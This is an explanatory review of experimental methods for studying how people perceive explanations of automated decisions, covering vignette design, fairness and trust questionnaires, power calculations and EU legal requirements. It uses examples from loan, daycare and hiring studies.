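# Testing whether people accept and understand explanations of automated decisions: vignettes, lab games, questionnaires and A/B tests

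## Explanations of automated decisions and the experiments that test them

Banks, employers and public offices use computer systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or largely by itself, such as refusing a loan or allocating a daycare place. Many of these systems derive their rules from past cases, and their calculations are too long and complex for anyone to follow, so lawmakers and engineers have asked for explanations to accompany the results. How useful an explanation is depends on the people who read it, so researchers study how people respond to explanations, using methods from social psychology and behavioural economics: written scenarios, questionnaires, comprehension tests, games for money and experiments on live services.

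Suppose a woman asks her bank for €15,000 to repair a roof, and the bank's system turns her down. As the decision subject, the person the decision is about, she wants to know whether the bank made a mistake, whether it treats other people the same way, and what she could change before she applies again. At a second bank, a loan officer sees the same application with a predicted 14 percent risk that she will not repay. The officer is a user, someone who receives a system's prediction and acts on it. The officer can overrule the system and may know things it has no data on, for instance that the applicant missed two payments while she was in hospital. A useful explanation helps the officer tell a sound prediction from a bad one. Advice on how to get approved next time, perhaps what the applicant wants most, is little help with that.

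In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between decisions that people are notified of about their own lives, which provoke feelings, and more neutral tasks, such as classifying images with a system's help. A finding about loan officers may therefore not hold for applicants, even when both groups read the same explanation.

### Kinds of explanation

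The refusal of the roof loan could come with any of the following statements.

| Kind | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract rule | The general rule, without its application to the case | "We lend only to applicants whose estimated risk of default is below 10 percent." |
| Causal | What produced this particular decision | "Your two missed payments raised your estimated risk from 9 to 14 percent, above our limit of 10." |
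| Counterfactual | What would have had to be different for the outcome to change | "If you had asked for €9,000 instead of €15,000, we would have approved the loan." |
| Feature-based | How much each piece of input information pushed the prediction up or down | "Starting from an average risk of 8 percent: missed payments +5, loan amount +3, long employment −2." |
| Placebo | The form of an explanation, with no information about the decision | "We refused the loan because your application did not meet the conditions for approval." |

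"Causal" here refers to what caused the decision, not the outcome being predicted. For example, missed payments can raise a person's risk score without causing them to default. Placebo explanations are mainly a research tool. If people respond to one as warmly as to a real explanation, they are responding to the courtesy of being given a reason rather than to the information in it.

Researchers also have to choose what to show within each kind of explanation. A single refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, some of them useless to the applicant. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, trained a model on real home loan applications and then asked 20 researchers which of its inputs an applicant could act on. Loan amount, repayment term, property area and the incomes of applicant and co-applicant ranked highest.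 Each counterfactual changed one of these inputs just enough for the model to approve the loan. Some participants still objected to the one about property area because they thought location should not count. Ahn and colleagues use a different classification, with six types that include comparisons with another applicant who got the loan and with the applicant's own earlier, successful self.

### What European law requires

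The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person (Article 22). It also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Article 15). Lawyers long disagreed over whether this gave people a right to an explanation of their own case.

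On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court thought it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which comes close to asking for a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims that the information contains trade secrets must show it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

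The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right. Under Article 86, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 86*), people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision. The right extends to decisions that an organisation bases on a system's output, so it can cover a refusal by the loan officer as well as a fully automatic one. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, which campaigns for a broad reading of the right, takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first where it applies (*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

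The right to an explanation formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed neither the article nor that date, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk in fields such as employment, education and essential services. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out. Because the right depends on that classification, it is doubtful whether an applicant could enforce it before then. The amended transitional rules also exempt most systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A change to the GDPR's rule on automated decisions,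 Article 22, was also proposed, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that a compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop it.

Under the Court's standard, the customer must be able to understand the decision and challenge it. Even if all of a bank's customers said they were satisfied with its explanations, that would not show that the bank meets this standard.

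### Four outcomes that can come apart

Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand a system, and tested understanding is how well they answer questions about it that have correct answers. Acceptance is their judgement that a decision or system is fair, trustworthy or tolerable, or behaviour that shows this judgement, such as not lodging a complaint. Reliance means that users follow a system's prediction in their own decisions, and overreliance means that they follow it when it is wrong.

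A placebo explanation might well raise perceived understanding without raising tested understanding, so that the applicant feels informed but could not name one thing to change. An accurate explanation can raise tested understanding and lower acceptance, because the applicant learns that the system uses something she thinks it should not. Most participants in the study by Schoeffer and colleagues named gender as the most inappropriate input, although it came last in the explanations that ranked the inputs by importance. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite earlier work by Lee and colleagues, in which some people found an algorithm less fair once they understood it, because its definition of fairness differed from theirs.

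Explanations can make the loan officer rely more on the system but make fewer correct decisions, which a researcher who measures only agreement with the system would mistake for success. Suppose the system is right on 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, the officer follows 75 of the right predictions and 8 of the wrong ones, and so decides correctly in 75 + 12 = 87 cases. With explanations, every prediction looks better founded, and the officer follows 79 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Reliance rises from 83 cases to 95, while correct decisions fall from 87 to 79 + 4 = 83.

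The numbers in that example are invented, but the pattern is a real concern. Ahn and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that detailed explanations improved people's understanding in some studies, but encouraged overreliance or reduced trust in others.

Two ratings from the same questionnaire can be only weakly correlated. Schoeffer and colleagues asked 58 people about refused loans and correlated their answers, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect one. Perceived understanding had a correlation of 0.69 with informational fairness, which is roughly whether people felt they had received a proper explanation. Its correlation with procedural fairness, or whether people thought the way of deciding was fair, was 0.23, which is not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with 58 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere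 from about zero to 0.46. It is still a good reason not to use perceived understanding and procedural fairness as stand-ins for each other.

### The instruments

A vignette is a short description of a situation for participants to judge, with details that the researcher varies systematically. Ahn and colleagues, for example, wrote one about Jane, a 67-year-old retiree whose bank refuses her a loan for home renovation. Vignettes give the researcher nearly complete control over what differs between two cases, and they allow the study of refusals that would be unethical to inflict. But the participants have lost nothing, and may judge an imagined refusal differently from a real one.

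Questionnaires collect ratings, usually of agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. They are cheap and work almost anywhere, including after a real decision, but they record only what people can and will report about themselves. Comprehension tests don't rely on self-report because their questions have correct answers, such as whether the system would have approved a smaller loan. They are somewhat less realistic, since loan applicants are rarely tested on how their bank's model works.

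In a lab game, participants make decisions with small but real consequences, typically money that depends on their choices. The researcher can observe behaviour and control the rules, but the setting is artificial and the sums are far smaller than a mortgage. An A/B test randomly shows real users of a service different versions of it and records what they do. It is the most realistic of these methods. However, the company decides what may vary, and the records may show that a customer clicked but not whether they understood the explanation.

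Most studies combine several of these. A vignette or a game supplies the situation, and a questionnaire or a comprehension test supplies the measurement.

### Comparing groups

A rating of 3.9 out of 5 for an explanation means little without a comparison. In the pilot by Schoeffer and colleagues, one group saw only the refused applicant's data, and their perceived understanding averaged 3.17. A second group also saw a ranking of the inputs by importance and averaged 3.87. A third group saw the data, the ranking and three counterfactuals, and averaged 4.12.

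Participants were assigned to groups at random. This matters because people who choose to read a long explanation probably differ from those who skip it, for instance in patience or education, and those differences alone could produce the gap in ratings. Random assignment evens them out on average, so a remaining gap larger than chance would produce is the effect of what the groups saw. Small groups are less likely to be evenly matched. The pilot had about 19 people per group, and the effect on procedural fairness was no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold after adjustment for participants' gender.

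Randomisation also cannot separate the effects of things that the researcher varied together. The third group received both counterfactuals and more information overall, so either could explain its higher ratings. Because every group received some explanation, the pilot cannot show how any of the explanations compares with no explanation.

In a between-subjects comparison, different people see different versions, while in a within-subjects comparison the same person sees several. A within-subjects comparison needs fewer participants because it cancels out stable differences between people, such as a habit of giving high marks. But participants can guess what the study is about, and the first version affects how they judge the second. The pilot used both types of comparison, since each participant saw only one style of explanation but judged two applicants, a man and a woman.

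Effect size is how large a difference is, not how confident one can be that it exists. A common measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of individual answers. The first and third groups differ by 0.95 points in perceived understanding. If individual ratings typically lie about one point from their group's average, d is roughly 0.95, which is conventionally considered large. If they typically lie about two points away, d is about 0.5, a medium effect.

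For three or more groups, researchers often use the share of all variation in the answers that group membership accounts for, written η² (eta squared). It follows from the F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation inside them:

η² = (df₁ × F) / (df₁ × F + df₂)

Here df₁ is the number of groups minus one and df₂ is the number of participants minus the number of groups. For perceived understanding in the pilot, F was 7.52 with df₁ = 2 and df₂ = 55, so η² is 15.04 / 70.04, or about 21 percent. For procedural fairness, F was 3.56, so η² is about 11 percent. The explanations affected people's sense of understanding more than their view of the procedure's fairness. Both figures are probably too high, because η² tends to overstate effects in small samples. Schoeffer and colleagues urge "utmost caution" with their numbers.

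## Designing a vignette experiment

The loan pilot by Schoeffer and colleagues had only 58 participants, and none of them judged a refusal without an explanation. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, included such refusals in a much larger experiment on public decisions in Germany. They showed 4,250 people letters in which an authority turns down a request, and varied the reasons given and whether an official or a computer system had made the decision. They wanted to find out whether good reasons make up for the lower fairness ratings that automated decisions tend to get. The revised paper of May 2025, *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, has the same sample and main findings, and a journal published it in 2026.

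### Choosing factors and levels

A factor is a feature of the vignette that the researcher varies, and its levels are the values it can take. Henning and Langenbach used three factors. The case had three levels: an asylum seeker who wants to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who wants a bilingual daycare place close to home, and a graduate who applies for a master's programme in psychology. The reasons had five levels and the decision-maker two, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 texts. A factorial design like this one combines the levels of each factor with those of the others. It lets researchers estimate the effect of each factor separately and see whether one effect depends on another factor, for instance whether reasons matter more when a computer decides.

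An experiment cannot show the effect of anything it holds constant. All 30 letters are refusals, so the results may not hold for approvals. The two levels of the decision-maker factor also omit a common arrangement, in which an official reviews a computer's recommendation. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) added this as a third level in two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. Human review closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and computer decisions, even when the reviewer did very little, but among Black liberal participants it only narrowed the gap.

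Levels also have to be believable. *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) describes two ways to set them. Researchers can vary each factor independently, which makes the effects easy to separate but can produce absurd cases, such as a 22-year-old loan applicant with 30 years in her job. Or they can take the values from real cases, which is more realistic, but factors such as age and experience are often correlated there, making their effects hard to separate.

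### Writing texts that differ only in the factor

In the daycare case, L works from home and has applied to three nearby bilingual centres for her three-year-old daughter. Every version of the reply tells her that the authority cannot offer a place, but the rest of the reply varies.

| Version | What the letter adds to the refusal |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Placebo | The authority follows the regulations that apply to daycare places. |
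| Abstract rule | Allocation depends on how much room the chosen centres have, so that children get care near home when their parents need it. |
| Causal | The abstract rule, and then: none of the centres L named has a free place at the moment. |
| Counterfactual | The abstract rule, and then: L might have received an offer if she had considered bilingual centres farther away. |

The causal and counterfactual letters contain the abstract rule, so comparing them with the abstract-rule letter nearly isolates the effect of discussing L's own case. But they are also longer, and a longer letter may look more careful. Padding the shorter letters with uninformative sentences would have tested this.

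In the daycare case, the causal and counterfactual letters differ in more than their logic. The causal letter gives a shortage of places as the reason for the refusal. The counterfactual letter points to L's own choice of centres and suggests a solution she had good reason not to want. Participants rated the causal letter 0.4 points fairer on a scale from 1 to 7. In the asylum case, both letters rely on the same fact, that the rules count only spouses and minor children as family and the man has a sister. The counterfactual letter scored slightly higher there, but not significantly. Henning and Langenbach found no significant difference between causal and counterfactual reasons across the three cases, but that average includes the uneven daycare comparison.

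The university letters have a different problem. In the vignette, the applicant graduated with a final grade of 1.90, and the abstract-rule letter states an admission limit of 2.10. Lower grades are better in Germany, so a participant who saw only the rule could notice that the applicant met the only numerical requirement and was still rejected. This letter raised fairness ratings by only 0.17 points over giving no reasons, while the placebo raised them by 0.51. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the rule may have been too long, which is possible, but the grade may also have confused participants. A pilot in which a few people read the letters and think aloud can uncover such problems with little effort.

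### Why one letter needs an empty reason

In a 1978 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had experimenters ask people at a copying machine to let them go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed to a bare request, 94 percent agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent agreed when the experimenter's reason was having to make copies, which explains nothing. With 20 pages, 24 percent agreed whether or not they heard the empty reason, and 42 percent agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush.

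In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested the idea with a computer program that gives nutrition advice. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. But the study had only 30 participants in three groups, so only a very large difference would have shown up.

The placebo letter applies the same logic to public decisions. The table shows how much each kind of reason changed fairness ratings in Henning and Langenbach's experiment, in points on a 7-point scale, compared with a letter without reasons. The last column shows the estimated gap that remains between officials and computers.

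| Reasons | Effect when an official decides | Effect when a computer decides | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Placebo | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Abstract rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Automated decisions seemed 1.22 points fairer with causal reasons than with none. A placebo sentence, which gave no information about the case, produced 0.30 points of that gain, or about a quarter. For officials' decisions, the share was nearly half. Without the placebo condition, the whole gain would have seemed to come from information about the case. In the university case, an official's placebo letter scored about as well as the letters that discussed the applicant's record.

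This placebo gives L an assurance that the authority followed rules rather than acting on a whim, but nothing she can use to check or contest the decision.

Many experiments have no placebo group. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), a study of job rejections in Austria, compares letters that explain why other candidates were better qualified with letters that give no explanation. The explanations raised most ratings, but the cause could be either their content or the courtesy of giving any explanation at all.

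### Confounds in the wording

A confound is something that changes together with the factor and could explain the result instead. In the German experiment, the officials' letters are signed by someone called Meyer and do not mention how the decision was made. The automated letters are unsigned and state at the start that no human took part. Participants who read an automated letter therefore also learn that L has no named person to contact, and their attention is drawn to the procedure. The gap of 0.58 points includes any effects of these differences.

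The name of the system can also matter. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Markus Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) asked each of 397 people about one of ten terms for a system. The term accounted for 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 18 percent of the variation in how competent it seemed. It did not significantly affect whether people thought the system would outperform a human at tasks such as medical diagnosis.

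In a second experiment with 622 people, Langer and colleagues reused vignettes from a 2018 study by Lee, in which a manager or an algorithm either assigns maintenance work or evaluates call-centre staff. They changed little except the term for the algorithm. Overall, participants rated an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer and more trustworthy than "artificial intelligence". When the task was assigning work, they trusted the human manager significantly more than an "algorithm", an "automated system" or "artificial intelligence", but not significantly more than a "computer program" or a "robot". Lee had found no significant difference for this task, so whether the study counts as a successful replication depends on the term used. However, only about 45 people read each term for each task. With groups that small, one difference can be significant while another of almost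 the same size is not.

Henning and Langenbach told participants that the decision was made "completely automatically" and did not mention AI, although the title of their revised paper refers to a "Human-AI" gap. People might have reacted differently to a letter that named AI.

Even details added only to make a vignette realistic can carry meaning. In *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016) asked people in Vienna what fictional employees should earn, and gave each occupation its own surname. They realised only afterwards that names such as Weber (weaver) and Schmidt (smith) might evoke associations. They considered the effect negligible, but could have avoided the question by shuffling the names.

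### Applicant or onlooker

Henning and Langenbach's participants were onlookers who judged how an authority treated somebody else. In *Rejected by an AI?*, 921 people imagined that they were Ms or Mr Huber and had just failed to get a job as a senior marketing manager. In *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021) asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that a human or an automated agent had denied their own vacation request.

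To learn whether the public would tolerate automated daycare allocation, a researcher needs participants to judge it as onlookers. To predict how rejected parents will react, it is better to put participants in the applicant's role. This role demands more imagination, and Aguinis and Bradley advise choosing participants who know the situation, because answers may otherwise be artificial. Healthcare workers, for example, know what it is like to ask for time off, but few of the 921 Austrians are likely to have applied for a senior marketing job.

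People's own circumstances can matter even when they are only observers. In the daycare case, participants with children gave fairness ratings 0.15 points lower than other participants did, after adjustment for differences such as age and education. Parenthood wasn't randomly assigned, so this only hints that having something at stake makes people harsher. A direct test would randomly assign half the participants to the role of the person affected and half to the role of observer.

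Aguinis and Bradley recommend making vignettes more immersive, for example with video, which fewer than 6 percent of the studies they reviewed had used. But video can mean paying actors, whose looks and voices introduce new confounds. For decisions that arrive by letter, a realistic letter is probably immersive enough. Still, Janböcke, Löffler and Hassenzahl (2020) observe in *Using Experimental Vignettes to Study Early-Stage Automation Adoption* that, with their own first-person vignettes, participants think about the situation more than they experience it. Participants' answers may also differ from what they would actually do.

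### Assigning participants and checking that they noticed

Each of the 4,250 participants read all three cases in random order, so the cases varied within subjects. The kind of reasons and the kind of decision-maker stayed the same across a participant's three cases but varied between subjects, in ten groups of 408 to 436 people.

Showing each participant only one version of the letter makes it harder to guess the purpose of the study. Someone who reads one letter from an official and an otherwise identical one from a computer will see what the researcher is testing, and may give the answer that seems proper. Steiner and colleagues showed each respondent either only men or only women for this reason, since few people would openly say that women should earn less. The disadvantage is that participants have nothing to compare the letter with. A person who has only seen refusals without reasons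 may not notice that reasons are missing.

With more factors, there can be too many versions for one respondent to read. The pay study had five factors and 162 possible employees, which Steiner and colleagues divided into sets of nine, one set per respondent. In *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* (2010), Atzmüller and Steiner explain that researchers can draw such sets at random or construct them systematically, and that the choice affects the analysis. A random draw is easier, but all the highly educated employees in a set might happen to be the experienced ones, which would make the effects of education and experience hard to separate. A systematic design also loses some information, but the researcher decides which. Steiner and colleagues gave up some information about how three or more factors act together so that they could preserve the effects of single factors and pairs.

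A manipulation check tests whether participants noticed the factor being varied. Henning and Langenbach asked two attention-check questions, about the city where the asylum seeker's sister lives and the subject the graduate applied for, but neither was about the decision-maker. Anyone who skipped the sentence about automation in effect read an unsigned letter from an official, which would probably make the measured gap too small. Langer and colleagues asked participants to recall the term they had read, and excluded the 24 of 722 who could not. But if "robot" is easier to remember than "technical system", this check removes more inattentive people from the "technical system" group, and the groups are no longer comparable.

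### Analysing the ratings

The analysis has to deal with two complications: each participant gave ratings for three cases, and the effect of reasons may depend on who decides. The fairness score is the average of two ratings, one of the decision and one of how appropriately the authority treated the person. Leaving out the other kinds of reasons and the participants' characteristics, the model is:

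fairness_ij = β₀ + β₁C_i + β₂A_i + β₃(C_i × A_i) + γ_j + u_i + e_ij

Here i is the participant and j the case. C is 1 if the participant read causal reasons and 0 if there were none. A is 1 if a computer decided and 0 if an official did. The term γ_j allows some cases to get higher ratings than others, u_i is the participant's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and e_ij is the remaining variation. The model is called multilevel because it separates variation between people from variation among one person's ratings.

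Without u_i, the 12,750 ratings would count as if they came from 12,750 different people, and the results would look too certain. The published standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, imply that stable differences between people make up a little over a third (about 0.375) of the unexplained variation. For comparing groups, the data therefore give about as much information as 12,750 / (1 + 2 × 0.375) ≈ 7,300 ratings from separate people.

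The interaction term C × A is 1 only for participants who read causal reasons for an automated decision, so β₃ is the extra effect that reasons have when a computer decides. Henning and Langenbach estimated β₁ at 0.82, β₂ at −0.58 and β₃ at 0.39. Compared with an official who gives no reasons, an official who gives causal reasons scores 0.82 points higher, a computer without reasons scores 0.58 lower, and a computer with causal reasons scores 0.82 − 0.58 + 0.39 = 0.63 higher. Causal reasons therefore shrink the gap between officials and computers by about two thirds, from 0.58 points to 0.19.

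Henning and Langenbach preregistered their study but describe the tests of these interactions as largely exploratory. An interaction can also be an artefact of the scale, if ratings of officials are so high that they have little room to rise. Henning and Langenbach checked for this and found that ratings did not cluster at the top of the scale.

In the asylum and university cases, the remaining gaps were not statistically significant, and Henning and Langenbach describe them as effectively closed. That seems right for the university case, where the gaps were 0.06 and 0.08 points. In the asylum case, the gap with causal reasons was 0.18 points, and the data are compatible with a true gap of 0.4.

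### Do reasons help computers more than people?

*Rejected by an AI?* also found that explanations helped more when an AI made the decision. On a 5-point scale, they raised the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.34 points when an AI had rejected the applicant and by a non-significant 0.05 when a human recruiter had. The interaction was significant for the fairness of the outcome and for how respectfully applicants felt treated. It pointed the same way for the fairness of the process and willingness to recommend the company, but was not significant. The paper mistakenly counts these two results as support for its hypothesis that explanations help human recruiters more, although both estimates point in the opposite direction.

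Schlicker and colleagues found the reverse for denied vacation requests. Leaving out the explanation lowered informational justice, or the sense of having received a proper explanation, only when a human had decided. People may expect a superior to justify a refusal but not expect scheduling software to do so. The explanations also appealed to norms of equality or equity, whereas the German causal letters named the fact that decided the case. Informational justice is narrower than overall fairness, so the findings do not necessarily conflict. The vacation study was also small for testing interactions.

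### How many participants

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of participants needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, n = 2 × 2.8² / 0.3² ≈ 174.2, so the study needs 175 people per group, or 350 in total. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

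An interaction is a difference between two differences. Suppose the researcher splits the same 350 people into four groups, who see a decision by an official or a computer, with or without reasons. Each of the two differences is now estimated from half as many people, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one difference from the other adds their variances, which doubles the variance again. To detect an interaction of 0.3 standard deviations, the researcher therefore needs four times as many people, about 1,400 in total or 350 per group. Detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect.

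In the German data, the standard error for the interaction (0.127) is also about twice that for the overall effect of causal reasons (0.064). Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the overall effect would take four times as many participants. The interaction was 0.39 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations of participants' average ratings, so groups of more than 400 were adequate but not excessive.

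Schlicker and colleagues had six groups of about 35 people. By the same formula, their study had 80 percent power to detect an interaction only if it was almost a full standard deviation. When a study of this size finds a significant interaction, the estimate is probably too large, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance.

Making ratings less erratic can partly compensate for having too few participants. Steiner and colleagues calculated from two pilots and a simulation that they needed 1,300 respondents to detect a 3 percent pay gap, but they could afford only 1,000. They had respondents describe their own job first and then judge the fictional salaries against their own. This made the ratings less erratic and helped make up for the missing 300 respondents.

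### Choosing between explanations

When an explanation has many attributes, a researcher can show people two versions at a time and ask which they prefer. Marketing researchers developed this method, choice-based conjoint analysis, to measure how much each attribute of a product contributes to its appeal.

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, treated explanations as products with three attributes. The first was the format, which was a counterfactual, a ranking of the factors that favoured the decision, or a ranking that also included factors against it. The second was the number of features mentioned, three or six, and the third was whether they were described in specific or general terms. In a first study, 216 people made six choices about online advertisements and six about rejected loan applications.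 In a second, 960 people made six choices about large or small loans that were approved or refused.

From the choices, a statistical model estimates a part-worth for each level, the amount it adds to or subtracts from an explanation's appeal. If U₁ and U₂ are the sums of the part-worths of two explanations, the probability that a person prefers the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(U₁ − U₂))

For rejected loans in the first study, the average part-worths were 0.13 for a counterfactual, −0.03 for a one-sided ranking, 0.46 for six features, −0.46 for three, and 0.34 for specific terms. Adding these gives 0.77 for a one-sided ranking of six specific features and 0.01 for a counterfactual with three specific features. The model predicts that someone with average preferences would choose the ranking over the counterfactual about 68 percent of the time. The ranking's lead comes entirely from its extra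 features, which add 0.92 to the difference, while its format subtracts 0.16. Researchers who compared only these two explanations might have attributed the lead to the format.

The method yields a lot of data from each participant. Aguinis and Bradley cite a rule of thumb of at least five scenarios per attribute, which would mean at least 15 here. Ramon and colleagues could use just six choices per context because their model supplements each person's answers with information from the other respondents. This gives good estimates of averages but less precise estimates for individuals.

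Conjoint studies need as much care over wording as other vignette studies. In this study, the rankings contained numerical weights and graphics, while the counterfactuals were sentences with a double negative, so the part-worth for format reflects presentation as well as logic. Participants also chose on behalf of a fictional customer and judged the explanation rather than the decision. An applicant may prefer one explanation to another but find the refusal equally unfair with both.

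For refused loans, neither study found a significant preference for any format. Similarly, Henning and Langenbach found no overall difference in fairness between causal and counterfactual reasons. When the bank had approved the loan, participants clearly preferred the rankings. Approved applicants have little use for a list of things that would have led to a refusal.

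## Questionnaires that measure acceptance

Researchers infer how fair an applicant thinks a refusal was from her answers to a questionnaire. They usually ask her to rate several related statements, called items, and average the ratings into a score. Relying on a single item is risky because participants may misread it or take "fair" to mean "favourable". Averaging several items partly cancels out such errors.

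### Building and checking a scale

Reliability is how consistently a scale measures whatever it measures. Most studies report Cronbach's alpha, which is approximately:

α = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. A very high value can mean that the items repeat one another. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, measured trust with two items that correlated at 0.94, so the second added almost no information.

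Alpha also cannot show whether two scales measure different things. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. *Exploratory* factor analysis derives the groups from the data, while *confirmatory* factor analysis tests groups specified in advance. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-item scale of trust in AI, with items on benevolence, integrity and competence. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966 after measurement error was removed, and the study merged them. The merged scale had an excellent alpha of 0.94, but its items would have given little support to a claim that something raised perceived benevolence and left perceived integrity unchanged.

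Another check, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, compares the correlations between items from two different scales with the correlations between items within each scale. Suppose fairness items correlate on average at 0.7 with one another and at 0.6 with trust items, while trust items correlate at 0.65 with one another. The ratio is 0.6 / √(0.7 × 0.65) ≈ 0.89. Under a strict rule, scales with a ratio above 0.85, like these, are too similar to separate. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the ratios between perceived value alignment and the perceived creepiness of a system ranged from 0.43 to 0.58, well below the limit.

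### Four kinds of justice

To measure fairness, most researchers start from a questionnaire that the management scholar Jason Colquitt published in 2001 for use in organisations. It distinguishes four dimensions of fairness, and people can judge the same case differently on each.

| Dimension | What people judge | Sample item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | The outcome | Is the result justified, given what the person contributed or how qualified they are? |
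| Procedural | The way of deciding | Did the decision-maker apply the procedure consistently? |
| Interpersonal | The treatment | Did the decision-maker treat the person with respect? |
| Informational | The explanation | Did the decision-maker explain the procedure thoroughly? |

The four dimensions are not always distinct in the data. *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice* (Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet, 2014) tested the scale in the public sector and found signs of a fifth factor, voice, which is roughly whether people could express their views during the procedure. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) shortened the scale for students and dropped one procedural item that blurred the distinction between factors. The remaining nine items fitted the four dimensions well on three common measures of fit and poorly on a fourth. The outcome and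 procedure ratings that Henning and Langenbach averaged had a correlation of 0.88.

### Trust scales

A common definition of trust, by Lee and See, is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust in this sense is a state of mind, which distinguishes it from reliance, a behaviour. The definition fits vignettes poorly, because someone reading about an invented bank is not vulnerable to it. Their answers may show how trustworthy the system looks rather than whether they would trust it with their own application.

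In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the trust scale that AI researchers now use most. They wrote its 12 items for automation in general. Seven items are about trust and five are about distrust, which they treated as opposite ends of one dimension. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. They found that a single dimension fitted the answers badly, while a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted acceptably.

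This matters for anyone who reports a single total. Suppose a loan officer finds the system competent but is wary of the bank's motives, and scores 6 out of 7 on all seven trust items and all five distrust items. After reversing the distrust items, so that 6 becomes 2, the researcher calculates an average of (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 ≈ 4.3. A colleague with no opinion who ticks 4 throughout gets 4.0. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure trust and distrust separately. Their case is good but not conclusive, since negatively worded items often form their own factor just because some people misread them or agree with everything.

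In 2025, McGrath and colleagues also validated the 12-item scale for current AI applications and developed a three-item version. The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that scores on both versions changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and that scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. This makes the short version practical for experiments with many rounds, although three items can hardly measure trust and distrust separately.

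Other recent scales target chatbots and similar tools. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) identifies four factors: emotional trust, trust in competence, perceived benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. This structure held across countries and genders. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) separates an emotional factor from a cognitive one. Both scales suit people who choose to use a system, and loan applicants usually don't. Researchers could reword the items for applicants, but would then have to validate the scale again. Few researchers revalidate scales they reword, although more than half of publications alter the wording of the trust scales they borrow, according to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite.

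### One style of explanation or several

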